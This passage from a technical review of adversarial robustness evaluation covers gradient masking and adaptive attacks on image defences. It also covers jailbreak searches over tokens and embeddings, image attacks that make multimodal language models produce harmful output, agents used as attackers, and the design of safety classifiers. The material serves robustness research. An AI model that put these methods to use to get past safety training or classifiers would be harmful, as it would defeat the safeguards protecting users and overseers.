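For the other models, Yadav and colleagues treat SPSA's weaker results as confirmation that there was no masking. But SPSA was often too weak to rule masking out. At a budget of 40/255 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, it left one Laplacian support vector machine with 69.24% accuracy, compared with 11.37% under PGD. Since SPSA missed so many of the adversarial examples that PGD found, it was unlikely to find others that PGD had missed. The study also used cross-entropy loss for all its attacks on images, including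 the only part of AutoAttack it ran, so a problem with that loss could have weakened all of them.

In Gomes's tests, SPSA barely lowered accuracy below PGD's result on two defences, although AutoAttack lowered it much further. At 8/255, feature scattering kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. For adversarial interpolation, the figures were 73.5%, 73.0% and 39.0%. SPSA still follows the slope of the loss surface, though it estimates that slope instead of computing it, so it can get stuck in many of the same places as PGD. A gradient-free attack is useful as a cross-check only if it is strong enough to find most of the examples that a working gradient attack would.

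A transfer attack can also serve as a cross-check, and one gave the first sign that thermometer encoding was masking its gradient. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence, since the two models may have different adversarial examples. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, Auto-PGD examples computed on the undefended network left the JPEG defence with 51% or 70% accuracy, depending on the loss, while the attack with BPDA left it with 1%.

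### Measuring masking by degree

Each of these tests checks one attack, while Gomes wanted a number for how badly a network masks its gradients. The two most successful measures compare the directions of perturbations. The first, which Tramèr and colleagues had also used, is the cosine similarity between a single-step perturbation and one from ten steps of PGD. The second, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive iterations. Low values mean that the attack has to keep changing direction, so the first gradient was a poor guide.

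The table gives results for some of the CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. "Single-step" refers to the one-step attack.

| Network | Accuracy, single-step | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Single-step/PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 66.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
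| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Single-step training, after it failed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both measures clearly separated feature scattering and adversarial interpolation from the other published defences, and they took much less computation than running AutoAttack. Gomes also got convincing results with the size of the gradient and the error of a linear approximation. A measure based on DeepFool did worst.

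The measures are weak evidence of masking. An undefended network, which nobody would say masks its gradients, scores as low as the one whose single-step training failed, even though PGD fools both on every image. A low score therefore means only that the first gradient is a poor guide over the whole perturbation budget. Gomes notes that scores also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a reliably robust network of the same type for comparison.

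The evidence for the similarity measure is also partly circular. Gomes judged it by how well it tracked the accuracy gap between single-step attacks and stronger ones. Because it measures how much single-step and PGD perturbations differ, it should track that gap even if it captures nothing more.

A high score can also be misleading, because the similarity measure assumes PGD finds a good direction. On the rippled classifier with a budget of 0.15, the single step and PGD both end at (0.65, 0.65), so their similarity is 1, the best possible score, even though both moved directly away from the adversarial examples. The measure is most useful for choosing which networks to examine first, and a network with a good score still needs to be tested with a strong attack that doesn't rely on the same gradient.

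## Defences that passed standard attack suites and failed tailored attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier, while an adaptive attack is tailored to one defence. An adaptive attack may succeed where a standard suite failed because it searches harder, with more steps, restarts or averaging, or because it optimises a different objective, by using another loss or attacking a modified copy of the defence. An evaluator can search harder by using more computing time, but has to understand the defence to choose a better objective.

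### Thirteen published defences

By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that these tests were often too weak. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found a stronger attack against each. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results.

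The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the defences, at the budgets used to test each one.

| Defence | What the new attack changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Larger steps, more steps, restarts and a second attack | 48% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Estimated the slope from 20,000 nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged gradients over the defence's randomness | 57% | 43.9% |
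| Error-correcting codes | Removed unstable calculations and targeted each wrong class in turn | 57% | 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Targeted each wrong class in turn, along with its detector | 30% | 11% |

Ensemble diversity is the clearest case of a defence that failed when the attack was optimised further. Its designers tested it with ten steps of PGD, each of size ε/10, so the attack could only just reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced accuracy to 7%, and the attack of Brendel and colleagues, which walks along the decision boundary, reduced it to 0%.

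More steps would not have been enough to break several of the other defences, because their designers' attacks maximised the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and even a perfect optimiser can fail when the loss is inconsistent.

Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class a detector and rejects an input unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once. Suppose that a detector accepts scores above 0.5 and that an attacker maximises the sum of the nine wrong-class scores. An input that scores 0.4 on all nine has a sum of 3.6, but the defence rejects it. An input that scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for the other eight wrong classes has a sum of only 1.7, but it gets through if the classifier also predicts "dog". Better optimisation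 would not fix this attack, because the rejected input has the higher sum.

Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and to look for the few parts of a defence that matter. One defence built on generative models computed four loss terms for each class. Its designers had attacked the whole defence at once and failed, but only one term had much influence on the class scores, and optimising that term alone fooled the classifier. To evade the defence's detector too, Tramèr's team made the class scores match those of a clean image from another class, which reduced accuracy to 1%.

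Another defence accepted an input only if random noise left its label unchanged and an adversarial example lay close by. Its designers had attacked it with a weighted sum of four losses, using BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead built an input with both properties directly. They found a high-confidence adversarial example, then used binary search to move it back towards the original image until it was near the decision boundary. This cut accuracy to below 1%. They recommend using BPDA only as a last resort when a loss has no gradient.

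AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences and only partly succeeded on two that the tailored attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because for any given attack, one can build a weak defence that stops it.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. It seemed more promising than most because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%, it needed no adversarial training, and they reported robust accuracy of 72% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

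The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and classifies the whole stack. It also attaches a small classifier to several of the network's intermediate layers, on the theory that an attacker will struggle to fool them all. An operator called CrossMax then combines their scores:

1. For each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favourite class gets zero.
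2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest of the remaining scores. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 9), and an attacker has produced the 9. Averaging gives cat 3.3 and dog 4.3, so it picks the wrong label. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−8, 0). Its second step changes nothing here. With k = 2, it then takes the second-highest score for each class, which is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so it picks the right label despite the third layer's extreme scores.

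The final scores no longer respond to small changes in the third layer, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets no information from that layer. The layer that supplies each final score can also change as the input changes, which makes the gradient change abruptly.

People could also interpret the defence's gradients, which seemed to be another strength. An attack that started from a blank image and optimised it towards "cat", with no distance limit, produced cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were usable and that the network relied on the same features as people, as robust networks often do.

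Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found warning signs of gradient obfuscation with two existing tests. They plotted the loss over a plane in the input space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother but left a large local minimum, while averaging over the randomness smoothed the overall shape but left small spikes.

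They also ran the planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues. The original attack found the planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time, well below the 95% the test's designers require.

The team then trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset at 8/255. They repeated each evaluation ten times because the defence is randomised. The larger networks behind the 72% figure were not public. The table gives average robust accuracy, and a plus sign means the attack keeps the changes from the row above.

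| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, more steps and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, with the same transfer and EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + a larger budget early in the run | 15.3% | 16.0% |
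| + 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the transfer step lowered accuracy the most, accounting for 21.4 percentage points of the total 50.5-point drop from the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. In this step, the team replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that copy and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The result also showed that CrossMax was obscuring gradients rather than making the network robust. If it had made the network robust, adversarial examples from a copy without it should have failed on the real defence.

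The last PGD step lowered accuracy by another 16.2 points, but it combines several changes, so the table cannot show which of them mattered. On CIFAR-100, switching from AutoAttack to 500-step PGD lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and the transfer step lowered it by 12.4. The 0.9-point difference between these drops is smaller than the variation between runs.

The Auto-PGD rows help to separate the effect of changing the objective from that of searching longer. The team kept the optimiser, loss and number of steps from AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, but attacked the copy and averaged 100 gradients per step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.4%. The averaging took a lot of computation, but raising the number of steps to 1,000 gained only 1.5 points. Most of AutoAttack's failure therefore came from following the wrong gradient rather than stopping too soon.

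The interpretable gradients had been misleading. Robust networks often have them, but networks with little robustness can have them too. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, also had interpretable gradients, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 15%.

Fort, whose defence was under attack, found a serious error in the first version of the evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the ℓ∞ limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a colour value could have moved by up to k × 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times the allowed size.

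For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues split the work between two programs. One runs the attack and saves the final images to disk, and the other only tests those images against the original data and defence. This check protects both the defender and the attacker's reputation.

### Purification with diffusion models

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary classifier sees the image, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did. Newer versions use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The defence first adds noise to the input,

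x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where η is standard normal noise and α sets how much of the image survives. It then runs the model's denoising steps to recover a clean image. If α is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, around ten times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation and the model restores only what belongs in a natural image.

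DiffPure, an early diffusion purification defence, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). But an attacker has to differentiate through all the denoising steps, and storing every intermediate calculation takes too much memory. BPDA can avoid this by treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, but this works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that they substantially change even clean images, so the identity is a bad approximation. It approximates blurring and JPEG compression much better, and BPDA works against those defences.

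Attackers can save memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when its gradient is needed. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report problems in all the earlier implementations of this method for diffusion purifiers:

- Rounding made the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
- Attackers averaged too few random draws, so the gradients were noisy. The new code runs the draws in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
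- Some purifiers repeatedly compare the image in progress with the original input. The old code left this comparison out of the gradient, although in several recent defences it is the only way the input affects the result.
- For purifiers of that kind, the backward pass also has to reuse the exact noise of the forward pass, and the old code did not ensure this.

Kassis and colleagues also object that most evaluators purified the final image only once before checking the label. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier after 30% of purifications. A single check would miss this attack 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had made the same objection in *DiffHammer* and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed.

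With correct gradients, AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks even when Kassis and colleagues checked only one purification. When they checked several, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. That figure isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 70.64%, because checking several purifications lowers accuracy even if the attack stays the same.

Earlier attacks had also changed the objective. DiffAttack added losses at intermediate denoising steps, while DiffHammer concentrated on the purifications that were easiest to fool. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications can mislead an attack because different ones require different changes to the input. Once Kassis and colleagues had corrected the gradients, they found that both modifications did worse than a standard attack. They also found that DiffHammer's code computed its gradients incorrectly, which makes its comparison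 with standard attacks hard to trust.

Kassis and colleagues support this with a theorem that an attack through the whole defence steers the diffusion model itself into producing images the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the assumption that a purifier always returns natural, harmless images. But the theorem describes what the attack optimises, not how often it succeeds, so the case against these defences still depends on the experiments.

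Much of the remaining resistance comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removes this protection by testing a deterministic white-box attack. It concludes that diffusion-based purification works mostly by using random choices to obscure the effective attack directions, and does little to remove perturbations.

A defender can use the randomness better by purifying several copies and taking a majority vote. In the example above, a vote over nine copies would be wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. Kassis and colleagues found that voting preserved some robustness against norm-bounded attacks. They then adapted an image watermark removal method that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, and this cut robust accuracy to roughly zero even with voting. The attack limits how different the image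 looks instead of using an ℓp budget. The result shows that the defence is weak against changes people may not notice, but not that accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

*TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard diffusion purifiers have 0.0% robust accuracy under this attack and proposes a new purifier, which it reports is substantially more robust. The evidence comes from the new purifier's own designers, who averaged 20 random draws per step, far fewer than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues' code allows. They also tested it on adversarial examples computed on a standard purifier, but the failure of such examples to transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

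### Purification by compression

Compressing an image is a way to purify it that takes much less computation. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed several compression models in front of undefended ImageNet classifiers. Some models, such as Hyperprior and ELIC, are designed to reproduce the original as closely as possible. Others, such as HiFiC, are designed to produce realistic images and fill in plausible texture where detail has been lost. CRDR's level of realism can be adjusted.

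The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier after ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The attack in the last column uses BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the compression model.

| Compression model | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | True gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
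| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior's robustness came entirely from gradient masking. PGD through the defence had no effect, while an attack that ignored the defence did considerably better. The team also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and ran 400 steps. At 16/255, accuracy was 76.58% with random numbers and 77.84% with the real gradient, so the real gradient did not help the attack.

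With CRDR, by contrast, the true gradients gave a much stronger attack than either substitute, as expected if they lead towards adversarial examples. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides genuine robustness, and part of the evidence supports this. In a longer test on 5,000 images, CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy after 400 steps at high realism, compared with 7.68% at low realism.

The longer test also shows that the ten-step figures overstate the defence's robustness. At high realism, accuracy was 36.10% after 10 steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Tailoring the attack by taking gradients from CRDR at a different level of realism had much less effect, lowering the ten-step figure from 35.88% to 34.50%.

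The 19.22% is still only an upper bound, because all the attacks that aimed at misclassification used cross-entropy and the effect of the margin loss is unknown. Two results are signs of some masking. With CRDR in place, the loss surface varied about six times as much as the classifier's own at either level of realism, and at 16/255 attacks using the trained imitation sometimes did better than attacks using the true gradients.

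The link between realism and robustness is also less consistent than the CRDR results suggest. HiFiC is a high-realism model, but at 4/255 it did worse than ELIC, which does not aim for realism. Compression may help a fragile classifier a little, but adding CRDR in front of eleven leading RobustBench networks, which were already robust, lowered robust accuracy every time.

### Language-model agents as attackers

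Tailored attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test whether agents based on large language models can carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change each image, and has to return altered images that the defence misclassifies. Scoring requires no human judgement, because running the defence on the altered images gives the defence's accuracy.

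The team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and kept 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a course on evaluating robustness, where the code is short and easy to read. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

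General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team divided the work into four tasks. The agent first gets the defence to classify images, then makes it differentiable, then runs a single-step attack and finally runs PGD. The table shows the number of the 51 real defences for which each model completed each task.

| Model | Runs the defence | Differentiable | Single-step attack | PGD |
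|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. Other mistakes were ones that have also misled human evaluators. One agent made a defence "differentiable" by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents could run PGD but never found the right way to repair the gradients. Giving them the published attack on a defence did not help much.

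The agents did far better on the course exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%), but only about one in eight of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the real defences but broke only 13 of the exercises. Clean exercises are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on research code.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the July conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. A break in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the team may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

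The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. The closest newer evidence is on attacks against language models. *Claudini* reports that agents given more than 30 earlier methods and an automatic score devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones.

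## Attack search over text

Every attack so far has changed an image, where an attacker can change each colour value by a tiny amount. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest change an attacker can make to text is to swap, add or delete one token.

### Gradients that point between tokens

The model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and computes everything else from these embeddings. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, and PGD could follow it. But only a limited number of vectors correspond to real tokens, and a gradient step almost always ends at a vector that matches none of them.

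Suppose the two inputs of the earlier classifier, whose score is 3a + 4b − 2.5, are the embedding of a single token from a three-token vocabulary.

| Token | Embedding | Score | ℓ2 distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.41 |

If the input is A, a continuous search finds the boundary at (0.38, 0.34), 0.20 away. No token has that embedding. The nearest token to that point is B, which the classifier still labels correctly, so the attack fails. Only C changes the label, and it is twice as far from A as that point. An attacker who took steps of 0.05 and rounded to the nearest token after each one would never leave A.

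*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in real embedding spaces, where a random point near a token's embedding often rounds back to that token.

Attackers can instead use the gradient to rank whole swaps. If a token has the embedding e and its replacement has e′, the estimated change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) uses an estimate of this kind for one-word changes to text classifiers. The estimate is exact in the three-token example because the score is linear, and swapping A for C lowers the score by 1.6. In a real network, tokens can be far apart, and the slope at one may not predict the loss at another well. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the estimate imperfect, so its attack runs the model on the 50 highest-ranked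 swaps before choosing one.

Gradient masking can spoil this ranking too. If someone caps the score at 0.5, the gradient at A is zero and every swap gets the same estimate, although C still changes the label. An attacker who tried all three tokens would find C, but trying every option soon becomes impossible with a real vocabulary. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

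The same difficulty arises in attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's gradients, which *TIGER* (2026) discusses. These attacks work especially well on images, but on text they have to map the optimised embeddings back to valid tokens, and they often scale poorly to large models.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered ten-token texts from GPT-2's internal values by optimising a free vector for each position and choosing a real token only at the end. They measured the errors in that last step. Sometimes the search converged but the chosen token was still wrong, mostly among common function words, whose embeddings are close together.

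The search recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The researchers attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%, so the longer search probably contributed at least as much. An existing method that tested a real token at every step recovered every text and was about 27 times faster. The task is also easier than most attacks, because the internal values at each position let the search recover one token at a time.

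### What replaces the perturbation budget

For images, a small budget stands in for the condition that the picture still shows the same thing. For a harmful request to an AI system, the condition that matters is that the changed text still asks for the same harmful thing. Let H(x′) = 1 when it does. The fixed-budget form then becomes

maximise L(f(x′), harmful) over texts x′, subject to H(x′) = 1

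and the minimum-norm form becomes

minimise d(x, x′) over texts x′, subject to H(x′) = 1 and f(x′) = harmless

The first form no longer contains ε, so a complete rewrite serves the attacker as well as one changed letter, provided the request stays the same. The second form still includes a distance, but the attacker gains nothing from keeping it small. A defender needs to know whether any text meets both conditions and how much work it takes to find one.

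The new condition also removes a useful check for faulty attacks. An image attack with no distance limit should always succeed, so one that finds nothing must be faulty. With text, an unlimited search without H can succeed by turning the harmful request into a harmless one, which the classifier should accept. When H constrains the search, there may be no solution, so a failure no longer proves that the search is faulty.

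Nobody has a formula for H, and asking people to judge every candidate would take too long. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the "minimum" means something different under each one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes attacks that edit characters, words or tokens, some of which allow only synonyms or words that fit the context.

| Substitute | What the minimum is | How it can misjudge meaning |
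|---|---|---|
| Token edits | The fewest tokens swapped, added or deleted | Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word |
| Embedding distance | The shortest move in one model's vector space | Close neighbours can differ in meaning, and the nearest solution may not be a text |
| Semantic similarity | The smallest drop in a similarity score from another model | The scoring model makes mistakes, and a search can exploit them |

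The smallest change that alters a classifier's label is clearest when counted in token edits, and an evaluator can sometimes prove that minimum. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 20-token text has about a million single-token swaps. If none of them changes the label, an attack that only swaps tokens needs at least two swaps. Checking every pair of swaps would take about 480 billion tries, so this kind of proof quickly becomes impractical.

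Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that small differences in the number of tokens an attack may change can also lead to considerably different results.

Embedding distance gives a closer equivalent of a small step. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures a model's sensitivity to a token, without using gradients, by swapping the token for one of its nearest neighbours and seeing how much the model's answers change. But a neighbour may not have the same meaning. For example, "to" and "from" appear in similar places in sentences, and swapping them can reverse who pays whom. The distance also depends on the model, since different models have different embeddings.

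Semantic similarity comes closest to the real condition, which is that the altered text keeps its meaning. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) restricts each swap to words with similar meanings. This rules out many swaps that would change the meaning, but it also rules out paraphrases that rearrange the sentence, so a failed search leaves many texts with the same meaning untried.

Scoring whole texts allows paraphrases but relies on the scoring model. Williams and colleagues tested this with a harmless task, recovering the prompt behind a generated image. Their searches used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They raised the score effectively, but prompts from an ordinary image captioner often produced pictures closer to the originals.

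A high similarity score can also be weak evidence that an attack succeeded. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover texts of 15 to 24 tokens from a model's output. One method placed almost no tokens correctly, yet its answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.645 to the originals. An evaluator using a threshold of 0.6 would have counted the average answer as close in meaning.

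### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

An attacker can avoid rounding by feeding vectors directly into the model. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) studies the model's worst-case behaviour, so it defines these attacks with no limit on the size of the change, which leaves no minimum size to report.

Using these attacks, Schwinn and colleagues got the response they were aiming for on every test request to one open model, with an average of fewer than nine passes through the model. They describe this as several orders of magnitude faster than the token searches of the time.

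But the vectors they found did not correspond to any words, so someone who can only type cannot enter them. The vectors also cannot transfer directly to a model with a different embedding space. An embedding attack requires the model's weights and control of the software that runs it. Someone with that much control over a system protected by a safety classifier could switch the classifier off.

Embedding attacks are therefore a realistic threat for open models that people run themselves. For a hosted model, they show what the network would do with inputs its users cannot send. Every text corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so a proof that no sequence of vectors of a given length fools a classifier would cover all texts of that length. As with images, a failed embedding attack is not such a proof.

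### The brute-force test of 2023

In 2023, token searches did badly against chat models with safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two leading methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. Even with 30 tokens to change, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that the model was robust or that the searches were weak.

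To find out which, the team gave the searches problems that were known to have solutions, as the planted-example test does for images. They used GPT-2, which has no safety training, and harmless targets. GPT-2 nearly always continues some phrases the same way, such as "Barack" with "Obama", but a few preceding texts lead it to continue differently. The team searched the preceding texts by brute force, sampling a million when there were too many to try. They kept cases where about one text in a million produced a particular rare continuation. ARCA and GBDA then had to find any text that produced it.

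The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over eight sets. The search can choose 2 to 20 tokens in the original problems and more in the lower rows.

| Tokens the search may choose | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force had a success rate of 100% by construction, because the team had used it to find the problems. But if one text in a million works, a fresh sample of a million random texts would still contain a solution about 63% of the time. ARCA missed almost nine in ten solutions at the original length and more than two-thirds with ten times as many tokens.

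Because every problem had a solution, these failures reflected weaknesses in the attacks. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that methods that failed on GPT-2 were unlikely to succeed on the chat models, which were harder to attack. The failed attacks on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that it was robust. The test did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, though the team conjectured that better searches would find successful attacks.

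### Image inputs to language models

The same team also attacked language models that accept images. These models convert an image into vectors and process them along with the text embeddings. The whole computation from pixels to answer is differentiable, so the team used ordinary PGD, with up to 500 steps and no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack succeeded every time on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

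The average ℓ2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the others' averages are only about three to five times LLaVA's. The distances are also a poor measure of how noticeable the changes would be, because each search started from random pixels rather than a picture.

The image attack shows that some of these models could still produce harmful output despite their safety training, and that a continuous search could find inputs that triggered it. Someone who can upload a picture also gains part of the freedom of an embedding attack without controlling the machine that runs the model, though finding the picture this way still requires the model's gradients.

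The comparison with text is not controlled. The image search could change every pixel, while the text searches had a limited number of tokens, and the brute-force test used a different model and different targets. But ARCA and GBDA missed solutions that were known to exist, so the difficulty of searching over tokens explains at least part of the gap.

### What newer searches have changed

Skapars and colleagues also tested searches on problems with known solutions. They took random texts of one to ten tokens, recorded the scores that a small language model gave every possible next token, and tried to recover the texts from these scores. Their new method recovered 79.5% of the texts exactly, compared with 19.7% for the best older method and 10.1% for ARCA. ARCA's figure is not comparable with its 11.1% in 2023, because recovering the exact text is a stricter goal than finding any text that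 works.

The improvement depends on the information available and the length of the text. When the searches used only the model's written output, the best method recovered 3.6%. On the small version of GPT-2, with full scores, the new method's success rate fell from 93.7% for five-token texts to 0.2% for ten-token texts.

Skapars and colleagues call a failed search "ambiguous", since the text may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. Their method finds 90% of random four-token texts within 1,000 iterations, so they argue that a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token solution exists. This ignores how likely a solution was beforehand. For example, an evaluator who was 99% sure that one existed should still be about 91% sure after the search fails. Knowing the success rate helps evaluators interpret a failure, but it does not by itself give the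 probability that the classifier is robust.

The search's starting point also matters. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for prompts that would have produced a given set of documents, and a standard token search did much better when it started from a GPT-4 suggestion than when it started without one. An evaluator who ran the search only without a suggestion could mistake the effect of a bad starting point for robustness.

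Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past all twelve published language-model defences they tested, with success rates above 90% against most of them. They still judged gradient search on text unreliable.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 token searches on four open language models, giving each search the same amount of computation. Gradient-guided methods performed best, but a search that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as the field's standard gradient method. Gradient masking should therefore protect a text classifier less than it protects an image classifier against PGD, because a token search can still make progress by testing real candidates on the model.

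## Classifiers that screen harmful requests, by what the attacker can access

Developers put safety classifiers around AI systems because safety training alone does not stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Evaluators of image classifiers usually assume the attacker has full access. An attacker facing a safety classifier may have its weights or may see only a refusal, and the same gradient attack supports different conclusions in the two cases.

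### Four designs

| Design | What it reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | A request can look harmless and still lead to a harmful answer |
| Output classifier | The answer | An answer can look harmless to a reader who has not seen the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer together | It takes more computation |
| Activation probe | The guarded model's internal values | It depends on the model whose values it reads |

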